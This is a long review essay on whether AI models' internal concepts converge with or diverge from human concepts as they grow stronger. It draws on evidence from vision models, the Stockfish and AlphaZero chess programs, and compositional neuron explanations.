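In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes a curve of how interpretable models are as they get stronger. He attributes it to Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Simple models such as linear regression are easy to understand because people can read their coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are confusing. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled ones that only partly match anything real. Near human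 level, models have clear concepts that people recognise. Beyond that level, the concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien.

If the curve is right, experiments on models below human level could show named concepts fitting better with each increase in size. Extending that trend to stronger models would then give the wrong forecast.

Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the less advanced AlexNet, which gave some support to the rise towards clear concepts. The decline beyond human level was only a hypothesis. Hubinger suspected that it applied only to unaided people, and thought an overseer with enhanced abilities might still understand the models.

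In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah called the summary accurate and explained what he meant by alien concepts. Someone asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would be on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate without examining it, but he expected it to have abstractions that human players lack and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He pictured the abstractions on the downward slope as extremely useful to anyone who learns them but increasingly hard to learn. He said he had learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart even from ordinary image classifiers.

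"Alien" in this sense means hard for people to learn, so a vocabulary that can grow could still come to include alien concepts. With a fixed list, leaving out a useful concept can reduce performance even if people could have learned it.

Daniel Filan later reviewed the post and doubted even the rising part. Image classifiers seemed to use concepts close to human ones, but researchers didn't know how the networks constructed them. When researchers search widely enough for images that strongly activate a neuron, they find bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. Filan added that a system's concepts can be ordinary but still hard to find inside it, as neuroscientists know from studying brains.

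*Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a later post, asks whether the confusing middle part of the curve also exists in language models. It reports a discussion and contains no new experiment. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that one-layer transformers might be so simple that they come before the confusing part, and that current large models might not have got past it yet. The curve is difficult to test because almost any result can fit it unless researchers decide beforehand where each model belongs.

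Olah then commented that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He based it on observations that he called neither rigorous nor systematic. Among models that recognise handwritten digits, he found one with no hidden layer easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer very hard. He found larger image networks perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 easier still.

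He also offered explanations other than muddled concepts: small models may have memorised their training data, later models may have less superposition, or the pattern may be peculiar to vision. He thought superposition was the main reason language models are hard to interpret. If he is right, a better dictionary might make these models clearer without changing their concepts.

Another commenter suggested measuring the amount of capability that people can understand instead of the share. Suppose people understand all ten skills of a tiny model and 300 of a larger model's 1,000 skills. The amount has risen thirtyfold, but the share has fallen from 100% to 30%. The rising and falling views could therefore both be true of the same models. Systematic evidence for the rise is weak, since Zimmermann and colleagues found no effect of scale when they tested people on vision models.

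### The case for convergence

The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect humans and AI systems to share concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* summarizes it as the claim that basic features of the world lead almost all learning systems to the same concepts. This argument supports using a human vocabulary only if the world has natural divisions that don't depend on the observer, capable learners of very different designs find them, and human concepts correspond to them.

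*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* questions the first premise. There may be many ways to divide up reality, and which one a system uses may depend on its needs and design. An alien visitor could ignore things that people find important and name things that people overlook.

A language model that masters a human language may acquire the concepts in it, because it needs them to use the words correctly. This is a good reason to expect language models to have many human concepts, though they could also have others.

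*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The argument rests on three premises. The first is that pictures, text and other data all come from the same underlying world. The second is that every additional task rules out some ways of representing that world, so models that can do many tasks have fewer options left. The third is that larger models can express more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best solution, if there is one.

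Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the first premise is limited because different senses can capture different information. Touch, for instance, conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so a system that learned only from touch couldn't fully match one that learned from pictures.

Researchers can measure agreement between two models by comparing which inputs each treats as similar. For example, they can find the ten photographs closest to a given photograph in each model's internal representation. If four photographs are in both groups of ten, the overlap is 0.4. The average overlap over all photographs is the models' mutual nearest-neighbour score.

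Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more visual tasks agreed more with one another. They also gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the matching captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models about which items were similar.

Other researchers have disputed how far this convergence goes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated representations. For these scores, chance similarity grows with the width of the representation relative to the number of test inputs. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

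Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by randomly shuffling which inputs belonged together and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, agreement on the overall arrangement of inputs largely stopped rising with model size, but agreement on nearest neighbours kept rising. Chance agreement on nearest neighbours is also much easier to control for, at about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

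Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the trend, because it was applied to the best match among all layers. For one family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, using Huh and colleagues' data preparation, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

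Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger test sets. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs, but only the closest 0.001% of a million, so overlap on the larger set requires models to agree on much finer distinctions. In some tests by Shi and colleagues, overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set. Models may therefore agree on broad groupings more than on fine distinctions.

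### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Models could become more similar to one another while becoming less similar to people. If every strong image classifier learned to recognise objects partly by watermarks and backgrounds, the classifiers would agree more with one another about which pictures were similar, but less with people, who attend to the objects.

The argument that models' concepts converge on reality can even imply that they diverge from human ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that reality may be very different from how people conceive of it, in which case more accurate models would have less human-like concepts. Tasks that people can't do would also restrict how models represent the world in ways that they haven't restricted human thought.

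The argument therefore also needs the premise that human minds represent reality in the same form that models converge on. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states this premise and proposes to test whether the factors thought to make models converge also make them more similar to human brains.

Huh and colleagues cite some support for the idea that stronger models' concepts move towards human ones, including evidence that networks and people judge visual similarity in similar ways. This evidence is separate from the agreement among models, which doesn't imply agreement with people. Much of it also concerns visual perception, where people are already very capable and may have found many of the useful distinctions.

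### Vision models that look elsewhere

The best evidence of models moving away from people comes from image classification. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with people. Most of the human data came from an online game in which players selected the parts of a picture they thought would help a partner recognise the object. The game produced maps of the important regions for nearly 200,000 pictures.

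Fel and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel affected the networks' decisions. They then divided the correlation between the human and network maps by the correlation between the maps from two groups of people, which was 0.66. A score of 100% would mean that the network agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another.

The network DenseNet121 scored highest, at only 38%, and agreement declined among more accurate networks. The most accurate one classified 85.8% of pictures correctly but scored 22%, the same as a much simpler network with an accuracy of 63%. Only half of the networks did better than a single average map that was the same for every picture and mainly marked the centre.

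Fel and colleagues also tested how people and networks use these regions. They showed 199 participants pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. More accurate networks again differed more from people in how quickly their decisions improved as more of the picture became visible.

This conflict between accuracy and human-like attention was avoidable, at least for the networks tested. Fel and colleagues trained four networks with an added penalty for differences between their maps and the human ones. In one, a vision transformer, agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy improved by 4%. Two others showed similar gains, and the fourth became much more human-like with a minimal gain in accuracy.

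The result is encouraging for human constraints in general but is limited evidence about concept vocabularies. The penalty influenced which parts of the input the networks relied on but didn't restrict the concepts they formed from those parts. The experiment also didn't include the largest models of the time. Human guidance might help a network with limited data but hinder a stronger one.

The original divergence is also only weak evidence that people lack the necessary concepts. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that accurate networks use background textures, overall image statistics and even labels within the picture, and people have names for at least some of these. Fel and colleagues warn that some of the accuracy may come from shortcuts specific to the test. If so, a model that couldn't use them would score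 lower on the test without being less capable in practice.

Linsley and colleagues found a similar turning point in data from monkeys' brains. As networks improved at classifying images, they became better at predicting the activity of neurons in an area involved in recognising objects, until their classification accuracy reached about 70%. Above that, their predictions became worse. In a separate comparison of hundreds of networks, a network that outperformed people matched the neurons no better than a small network from four years earlier.

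The rise and fall resemble the peak in Olah's curve, but the decline in the brain data began at an accuracy that many networks had exceeded years before any of them outperformed people. A network that is less similar to a monkey's neurons is also not necessarily harder to understand, since it could represent a familiar concept in an unfamiliar way.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) also reports that larger models, longer training and other changes that usually improve classification made the networks agree less with human perception.

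### Errors and similarity judgements

Earlier studies of errors gave more support to convergence. Linsley and colleagues cite work in which more accurate networks made mistakes more like people's. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) shows why error consistency, a measure of this similarity, can't keep rising as accuracy improves. Error consistency is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 if their failures overlap only as much as chance would predict. A network approaching perfect accuracy has almost no errors to share with people, so its score must approach zero whatever concepts it uses.

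Wolff and colleagues also found that blurring the pictures made a network behave more like people, who saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. In their results, shape bias is how often an observer goes by an object's shape rather than its texture when the two conflict.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
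| Network, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Network, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

The blur removed fine detail that the network could use but people probably couldn't see in such a short time. It reduced the network's accuracy by six percentage points, to exactly the human average. Wolff and colleagues argue that any machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people don't.

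The experiment supports this for one kind of detail, but the general claim is too strong. A machine could also do better by using familiar features more reliably, and people might have used more of the detail with more time. The network was not retrained on blurred pictures, and retraining might have recovered some of the loss.

In studies of similarity judgements, people say which objects seem most alike, and researchers compare the answers with distances in a network's representation. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes a method by Muttenthaler and colleagues that adjusts a network to match these judgements. A simple adjustment made the network worse at other tasks. A version that changed the overall arrangement of objects but preserved the neighbourhoods within it maintained or slightly improved performance.

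The study suggests that a model's broad categories can become more human with little loss of performance if its fine distinctions are left alone. But a vocabulary strictly limited to human concepts would have to express those fine distinctions too, and the study doesn't show that people share them. The results are therefore consistent with either a small or a large loss of performance under such a limit.

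### How both trends can occur together

Models may converge with people on common concepts while their newest gains come from concepts people lack. The average similarity between model and human concepts would barely show this, just as a small gap in average loss can hide a large one on rare tasks. In the toy model of ranked skills, much of the later improvement still comes from many rare distinctions.

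*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that stronger models' concepts for things people perceive, such as dogs, will probably remain human-like, because there may be no better way to decide what people would call a dog than to use the same features they do. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change. Physics has replaced most of the ancient Greeks' concepts, but people still use much the same concept of a dog.

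The essay also predicts new concepts for specialised activities. Nobody needed the concept of a pawn before chess existed, and an AI system working in new fields might develop many concepts of this kind. But inventing and using new concepts takes computation, so a system may keep a familiar one if it works well enough. These arguments are plausible, but the essay does not measure how much performance depends on each kind of concept.

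They also don't explain why image classification networks diverged from people on ordinary objects. Shortcuts are a better explanation. If shortcuts are the cause, better tests and training data could reduce that divergence, but they wouldn't prevent a model from needing new concepts in physics.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to examine the concepts behind each new gain in performance instead of averaging over everything a model knows. No published study appears to have done this across a range of model sizes. Medical images with diagnoses established by laboratory tests would be suitable, because models would be judged against the test results instead of specialists' labels and could therefore outperform the specialists.

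Researchers could train two sets of models independently, each with one model of every size. They would use the first set to find images that a larger model diagnoses correctly and a smaller one does not. Some of the larger model's successes would be luck, so they would use the second set to measure how much better the larger model is on those images. Using images from hospitals that supplied no training data would reduce the influence of watermarks and similar shortcuts.

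Specialists would then record the values of named medical concepts for each image, taking as much time as they needed. A classifier would predict the diagnosis from these records alone. Because people supplied the values, no neural network could encode additional information in them.

If human concepts were sufficient for the new gains, the gap between the classifier and the larger model on the newly solved images would stay about the same at every size. If the gains increasingly depended on concepts outside the vocabulary, the gap would widen with each increase in size, even if the models' average agreement with human similarity judgements rose. The researchers would also have to check how well the specialists agreed with one another, because less reliable records on harder images could also widen the gap.

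Comparing the two independently trained models would help explain a growing gap. If both models grouped the newly solved images the same way but specialists grouped them differently, the models would probably have found a real pattern that the human vocabulary has no term for. If the two models also disagreed with each other, the gap would more likely come from peculiarities of each training run.

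## Whether superhuman performance comes from new concepts

A common argument holds that human concepts must become a handicap once AI systems outperform people. It has three steps:

1. A system that beats the best people does so because it makes useful distinctions that people don't make.
2. A vocabulary of human concepts leaves those distinctions out, and no combination of the named concepts can replace them.
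3. A model limited to that vocabulary therefore falls further behind as unconstrained systems rise above the human level.

Hewitt and colleagues rely on the first step when they say we don't yet know how to do the things we can't do. But a system can also beat people by using familiar concepts better. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. Only the third clearly requires concepts outside the human vocabulary.

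Suppose two chess players both know that it helps to have two bishops when the opponent has one. If the advantage is worth half a pawn, a player who values it correctly will make better decisions than one who thinks it is worth a quarter, even though both use the same concepts. A player who looks ten moves ahead instead of five also gains without any new concept, because positions are easier to judge after the complications are over.

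Chess is the closest thing to a controlled test of these explanations. The same program has used both hand-written human concepts and a learned evaluation, and its developers have compared the two over tens of thousands of games.

### Superhuman play with hand-written concepts

According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), chess programs, or engines, have followed the same basic design since Claude Shannon described it in 1950. The engine searches possible continuations, scores the resulting positions, and chooses the move that leads to the best score if both sides play their best.

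For decades, people wrote the rules that chess engines used to score positions. In Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, the hand-written evaluation included the value of the pieces, their mobility, king safety, threats, control of space, and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop. The engine calculated most of these terms for each side, took the difference, and combined the results into one number.

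Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also evaluated positions with features chosen by people. Later engines of this kind became far stronger than any human. The first step of the argument is therefore false as a general rule, because a system can be superhuman using human concepts if it applies them to enough positions.

Engines also kept improving well beyond the human level without a learned evaluation. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of test results, shows that the engine gained 207 to 242 Elo from version 7 to version 11, depending on the openings. Elo is a rating scale on which a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Over these versions the developers improved the search and adjusted the hand-written evaluation terms, so the gain doesn't show what an unchanged list of terms could achieve.

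Human concepts made each evaluation readable, but they didn't necessarily explain the choice of move. An engine may compare millions of positions before it moves, so a person could check any one position's scores for king safety and mobility and still have no short explanation of why the chosen move was best.

### What the learned evaluation added

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added NNUE, a small neural network that calculates a position's score directly from where the pieces are. The hand-written evaluation was still available, so they could play the program against itself with a different evaluation on each side. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports the first two results below. The third comes from the collection of test results, and the last from Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*, which also compares the two evaluations.

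| Comparison | Time for each player | Lead with the learned evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Same program, August 2020 | 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move, one processor thread | 93 Elo |
| Same program, August 2020 | 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move, eight threads | 89 Elo |
| Version 12 compared with version 11 | 5 seconds plus 0.05 per move | 174 to 217 Elo, depending on the openings |
| Estimate for the evaluation removed in 2023 | Not stated | About 250 Elo |

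Version 12 also had a better search, so the third row doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluation. Estimates of that version's improvement also vary, and Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* gives the lower figure. The 2020 tests provide the cleanest comparison. In those tests, the program with the learned evaluation had an expected score of about 63%.

The advantage of the learned evaluation may depend on how much the engine searches, even though the Elo lead was almost the same in these two tests. The second test allowed twice the time on eight times as many threads. Draws, which hold the Elo difference down, rose from 45% of games to 61%. The program with the learned evaluation won 2.8 games for every one it lost in the shorter test and 4.8 in the longer one.

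Stockfish's developers have a measure that allows for this. They play each opening twice, swapping colours, and compare how many pairs of games each version wins. Applying their formula to the published counts gives a lead over the hand-written evaluation of 61 in the shorter test and 83 in the longer one. By this measure, the hand-written evaluation was a greater handicap when both versions searched more.

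The handicap also grows if we convert it to thinking time. In Stockfish's older tests, doubling the time added about 130 Elo for games starting at 10 seconds per player, but only about 73 for games starting at 60 seconds. By that measure, the learned evaluation helped as much as multiplying thinking time by about 1.6 in the shorter 2020 test and 2.3 in the longer one. The conversion is rough because it uses measurements from an earlier version, but the pattern matches that of a constant gap in nats, which corresponds to a growing multiple of compute.

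However, a gap of this kind can apparently grow even when neither engine is limited to named human concepts. Versions 14 and 17 both rely on learned evaluations, yet to match version 17, version 14 needed about 6 times as much time in games of 10 seconds per player and about 16 times as much in games of 60 seconds.

No published test appears to compare the two evaluations at fixed search depths. The 2020 results vary time and thread count together, so they are only indirect evidence of how depth affects the gap.

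### What else the gap includes

The measured gap between the two evaluations probably understates how much more accurate the network was on each position, because using the network also slowed the search. The Stockfish project estimates that the learned evaluation typically halves the number of positions the engine can search per second. In a separate test, making a 2023 version of the engine about 46% slower lowered its rating by 68 Elo.

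Tuning favoured the hand-written evaluation at first, because its developers had been testing and adjusting it for years, while the network was new. After the switch, tuning favoured the network, because the developers kept training better networks but left the hand-written terms as they were. The rise from about 90 Elo to about 250 is therefore partly the result of stopping work on the hand-written evaluation.

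The gap also depends on the rest of the program. One user in the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* reports that version 16 without its network was 30 to 40 Elo stronger in fast games than the last version before the network was added. It still ranked among the top 14 or 15 engines. The test was informal, but it suggests that improvements elsewhere in the program also helped the old evaluation.

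A more basic problem is that the hand-written terms were a poor sample of human concepts. The engine had to calculate them very quickly, so they were simple formulas. Strong players also use concepts that are hard to program, such as a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break through. The estimated loss of 250 Elo comes from using one programmed set of concepts, so we can't infer from it how much an engine would lose by using all the concepts that players recognise.

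The two evaluations also combined information differently. A network can learn that an exposed king matters much more when particular enemy pieces are nearby, along with thousands of similar interactions, whereas the developers of the old evaluation had to choose by hand which interactions to include. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the old evaluation combined its concepts. A concept bottleneck has a similar limitation if its output layer can only add the concepts' contributions.

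The network's training makes it even harder to separate new concepts from deeper search. The developers trained it to predict the scores that positions received after a search of moderate depth. For the earliest networks, those scores presumably came from the hand-written evaluation. If a knight will be trapped in four moves, the score from a formula that counts pieces won't change until the search reaches the capture, but a network can learn the arrangement of pieces that usually comes before it. That arrangement may have no name, but it matters because it usually leads to losing a piece, which every beginner understands.

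Endgames provide some evidence that the network learned such regularities. A tablebase lists the correct result for every position with a small number of pieces. Access to tablebases for up to six pieces added 15.8 Elo to version 11, 7.2 to version 12 and only 2.7 to version 15. The tablebases helped less after the network was introduced, so the engine's own evaluations of these positions had probably improved. The network may not account for all of this change, because the search had also changed and version 13 gained more from the tablebases than version 12.

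Human concepts soon added almost nothing to the network. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a hybrid from August 2020 that used the network when the two sides had fairly equal material and the hand-written evaluation otherwise. This gained about 20 Elo, mainly because of speed. The developers removed the old evaluation, apparently in July 2023, since Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) records the clean-up that followed. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the removal lowered the engine's strength by about 2 Elo, and the developers had hoped the old evaluation might provide useful inputs for the network, but it had not.

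This is good evidence that the network could do without the hand-written terms. It is much weaker evidence that a network limited to human concepts would play badly, because nobody tested one. A fair test would train two networks of the same size on the same scores, one receiving piece positions and the other only named concepts recorded by strong players. Both would then play under several limits on the number of positions searched. If the concept network played worse than the other by a wider margin at every limit as both networks grew, the restriction to human concepts would be a plausible cause.

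### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind chess program whose network estimates the likely result of the game and which moves are promising. A search uses these estimates to choose a move. The program learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, so if it learned human concepts, they are probably more than habits of human play.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in the network. They used terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and 116 concepts of their own, including pins, forks and details of pawn structure. For each concept, they trained a linear probe to predict its value from the 16,384 numbers in one layer's internal state, and repeated this for 20 layers and at many points during training. To check that the network had added something, they also trained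 probes on the raw board position and on random targets.

Many human concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's internal states than from the board. Many also appeared at about the same early point in training, when the program's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run produced very similar results. Self-play was therefore enough to produce information that corresponds to human concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict.

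McGrath and colleagues then tried to predict AlphaZero's value function, its estimate of a game's result, from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the value function depended mainly on material. King safety and mobility became important predictors only relatively late. Human players change in a similar way as they learn that an attack on the king can be worth more than a pawn. However, AlphaZero's choice of openings didn't simply repeat the history of human chess.

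The shift suggests that at least part of AlphaZero's improvement came from weighing familiar considerations better. But the probes' predictions tended to be incomplete, so human concepts didn't account for everything. The unexplained part could contain concepts people lack, or AlphaZero might have a better version of a familiar concept, such as king safety, than Stockfish's formula. A probe also shows only that information is present, so a concept could be easy to predict from the network without influencing its moves.

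*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of another chess network, uses the concepts programmed into Stockfish 8 because Stockfish has since dropped its hand-written evaluation and no newer readable one exists. Studies of stronger networks will therefore probably use the same list, which dates from 2016 or earlier, and any mismatch between a network's concepts and the list could partly reflect the list's age.

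In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations.

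A simpler explanation may be that deeper layers have to choose a move and no longer store information about control of the centre separately once it has influenced that choice. The comparison is also between layers of one network, so it doesn't show that networks move away from human concepts as they become stronger.

### A search for concepts that players lack

Schut and colleagues looked directly for useful concepts in AlphaZero that human chess might not contain. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal state and began with AlphaZero's plans. They later published the work in a journal as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

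For a given position, AlphaZero's search considers the line of play it prefers as well as weaker alternatives. Let z⁺ be the internal state at some point in the preferred line and z⁻ the state at the same point in a weaker one. The researchers looked for a direction v with as few non-zero entries as possible for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step they compared. Such a direction is consistently stronger in the good plan than in the bad ones. It might stand for restricting the enemy king, for example, if AlphaZero's preferred line did this and the alternatives didn't.

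A direction can separate a few plans by chance, so the researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They found positions that strongly expressed the concept and used AlphaZero's moves in them to train a student, an earlier and weaker version of the network. They then tested the student on new positions for the same concept. The candidate passed if the student's moves became more like AlphaZero's than they did after training on unrelated positions.

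Another filter tested whether the concept was new. Schut and colleagues collected the network's internal states for positions from AlphaZero's games and from games between strong human players. They then used spectral analysis to find the main directions in which each set of states varied. The states from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions, which suggested that those games contained something human play lacked.

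The researchers then tried to rebuild each candidate from the main directions of each collection. If, for example, 50 directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild a candidate with an error of 0.2, while 50 from the human games leave an error of 0.5, the candidate is easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's play and counts as novel. The researchers kept only the novel candidates.

This comparison measures which ideas appear in games, but players might understand an idea and avoid it because it is too risky to calculate at the board. Both collections also consist of AlphaZero's internal states, so the comparison doesn't directly show how people represent the positions. The result is better evidence that people underuse an idea in their games than that they lack the concept.

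In the final test, four top grandmasters first chose moves in positions that expressed the selected concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, without being given a name or definition for any concept, and finally chose moves in new positions. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the final round than in the first. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people don't yet have, but that people can learn from it.

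The improvement is encouraging, but four players are too few to establish its size. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse in the final round, all four would have improved by chance up to one time in sixteen. The study also had no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. Some of the gain could come from getting used to the kind of position in the test, or from guessing what AlphaZero tends to play.

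The method is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single direction, so it may miss any that the network represents in a more complicated way. It assigns one concept to each plan. If a plan combines two familiar ideas, such as gaining space and preventing a counterattack, the method may find a blend of the two and treat it as one new concept. The positions that the grandmasters learned from could therefore support the rival explanation just as well.

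The teachability filter adds another bias. It discards any direction that a weaker network can't learn from examples, so those that remain may be unusually easy for people to learn too. The study supports the claim that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas are learnable, but we can't infer from it what share of them are, or how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on the rest.

### When an idea counts as new

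A fixed vocabulary may lack ideas that people can learn, such as the alien concepts on Olah's curve. The claim that AI systems will outgrow human concepts altogether is much stronger, because it requires ideas that people can't learn, or can't use even after learning them.

One of AlphaZero's best-known habits shows how hard it is to separate new concepts from new uses of familiar ones. Press and Golubev recount that chess masters noticed it often advances the pawn on the edge of the board deep towards a castled king, which restricts the king's movement. Players already had words for pawns, kings and restriction, but they had not valued this plan as highly as AlphaZero did. A vocabulary with those three concepts could describe the plan, but only if the model could combine them and give the combination enough weight.

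Move 37, which Hewitt and colleagues use as their example of a machine-only concept, is a less clear case. AlphaGo's team estimated that a human player would have chosen it about once in 10,000 times. The move was unusual, but an unusual move can come from an ordinary idea and a long enough calculation. To show that it required a new concept, someone would have to identify a distinction that existing Go terms can't express and that also explains good moves in other positions.

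Go professionals have since adopted some of the moves that strong programs often play, such as an early invasion of the corner at the point on the third line from each edge, which players once tended to regard as premature. They could already describe the move and explain why they disliked it, so this change looks more like a revised judgement than a new concept. A player who copies the move and memorises the program's follow-up moves may also do well without learning whatever distinction led the program to them.

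In mathematics, distinguishing new notions from combinations of known ones helps little, because every defined notion is a combination of older ones. A mathematician defines a new term using existing ones, so anyone can in principle replace the term with its definition throughout a proof. But the expanded proof may be far too long to follow, and nobody might have found it without the shorter term.

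If experts judge that an AI-written proof only combines known ideas, a fixed vocabulary might be enough to state the proof, but a model limited to that vocabulary might not have found it with similar effort. Checking the proof by computer can't settle whether the system used a new concept, because the check shows that the proof is correct, not how the system arrived at the steps. An intermediate definition that also shortens proofs of other results would be better evidence of a new concept.

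### How well named ideas account for engine moves

Press and Golubev offer a way to test whether an idea works beyond a single example. They took 100 positions from master games, compared the engine's best move in each with a weaker one, and used Stockfish to generate boards that could follow each move. A language model then had to find a motif, meaning a yes-or-no rule described in words, that held after the best move but not after the weaker one.

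They also created boards in which the advantaged side began with the good move but later made a mistake. These boards look very similar to the successful ones, so they expose superficial rules. In one example, the rule "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the original groups but still held after the mistake, when the advantage was gone. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on three groups of eight new boards: those after the good move, those after the weaker move and those after a later mistake.

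Language models did badly when asked directly for explanations. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, averaged 0.031. Press and Golubev's method has a model write general rules and keeps those that hold more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. It then picks the rules that best fit the move being explained. The method raised Fable 5's average to 0.296, the best result in chess.

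These scores are useful for comparing methods, but they have no natural zero and don't mean that human ideas explain 30% of the engine's play. Each score is the lowest of three accuracies, so a rule that answered randomly for each board would average about 0.35. Real rules can score lower because they often give the same answer on all the related boards, which makes them wrong on at least one whole group.

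Choosing the best rule for each position from all eight language models raised the average to 0.660. Press and Golubev suggest that better rules or better selection could therefore improve the results. But this selection used the test answers. Picking the best of 24 random rules, three from each model, in the same way would give about 0.6, so 0.660 is weak evidence that the right named idea was usually available.

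In their other results, the rule that the player to move is ahead in material held in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones. One of the oldest concepts in chess thus still identifies most positions that a modern engine rates as a moderate advantage. Other successful rules described familiar features of a position in unusual detail. One compared the two sides by the percentage of their moves that could cost them the piece they move, and held when the opponent's figure was larger by 12 points or more. Players have no standard name for that quantity, but anyone who knows the rules of chess can understand it.

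Fifteen titled players also compared explanations without knowing which method produced them. They preferred the new method's explanations 59.9% of the time (95% interval 48.5% to 70.9%), so their preference could be due to chance. In Go, the method's best average was 0.314. One of its Go rules compared how many stones each side had in groups close to capture, again turning a familiar consideration into an exact count.

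Press and Golubev also used sets of ten motifs to predict which of two continuations Stockfish would prefer. Sets that scored higher on the first test tended to agree with Stockfish more often. Researchers could use the same procedure to measure how much performance is lost by using only human concepts. They would increase the number of named motifs and record how much disagreement remained with engines of different strengths. If the remaining disagreement rose with each stronger engine, even with hundreds of motifs and a flexible way to combine them, that would provide the evidence that the argument from superhuman performance currently lacks.

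## Vocabularies that are allowed to grow

The argument for a growing penalty depends on the list of concepts staying fixed while models improve. But people can extend the list by combining concepts that already have names, by labelling concepts a model has found, or by coining new words and learning what they mean. Each method can recover some of the lost accuracy, but requires longer descriptions, labelling work or learning time.

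### Combining existing concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied 512 neurons of a scene-recognition network, using photographs in which annotators had marked 1,105 concepts, such as water, rivers and the colour blue. For each neuron, they searched for a formula that picked out the same parts of the photographs as the neuron. The search starts with single concepts, joins others to them with "and", "or" and "not", and keeps the ten best formulas at each step. One result was "(water or river) and not blue".

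A formula's fit is the area that both it and the neuron pick out, divided by the area that at least one of them picks out. The average fit was 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with up to ten. For one neuron, the best single label was "bullring", with a fit of 0.05. Three concepts raised the fit to 0.12, and ten to 0.17. The ten-concept formula listed bullrings, pitches and the courts and fields of several sports, but excluded football fields and railings. Readers have to work out that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general.

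The gain in accuracy is small for the extra length. Each added concept takes about 12 bits to specify, because it is one of 1,105 names and can be attached in one of three ways. A ten-concept formula takes about 115 bits and a single name about 10, so the formula is eleven times as long but fits only 1.7 times as well on average. Even at the fit of 0.17, the neuron and the formula share only about 29% of their areas, if the areas are equally large. Longer formulas helped little, but in a second network, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, the fit was still improving beyond 30 concepts.

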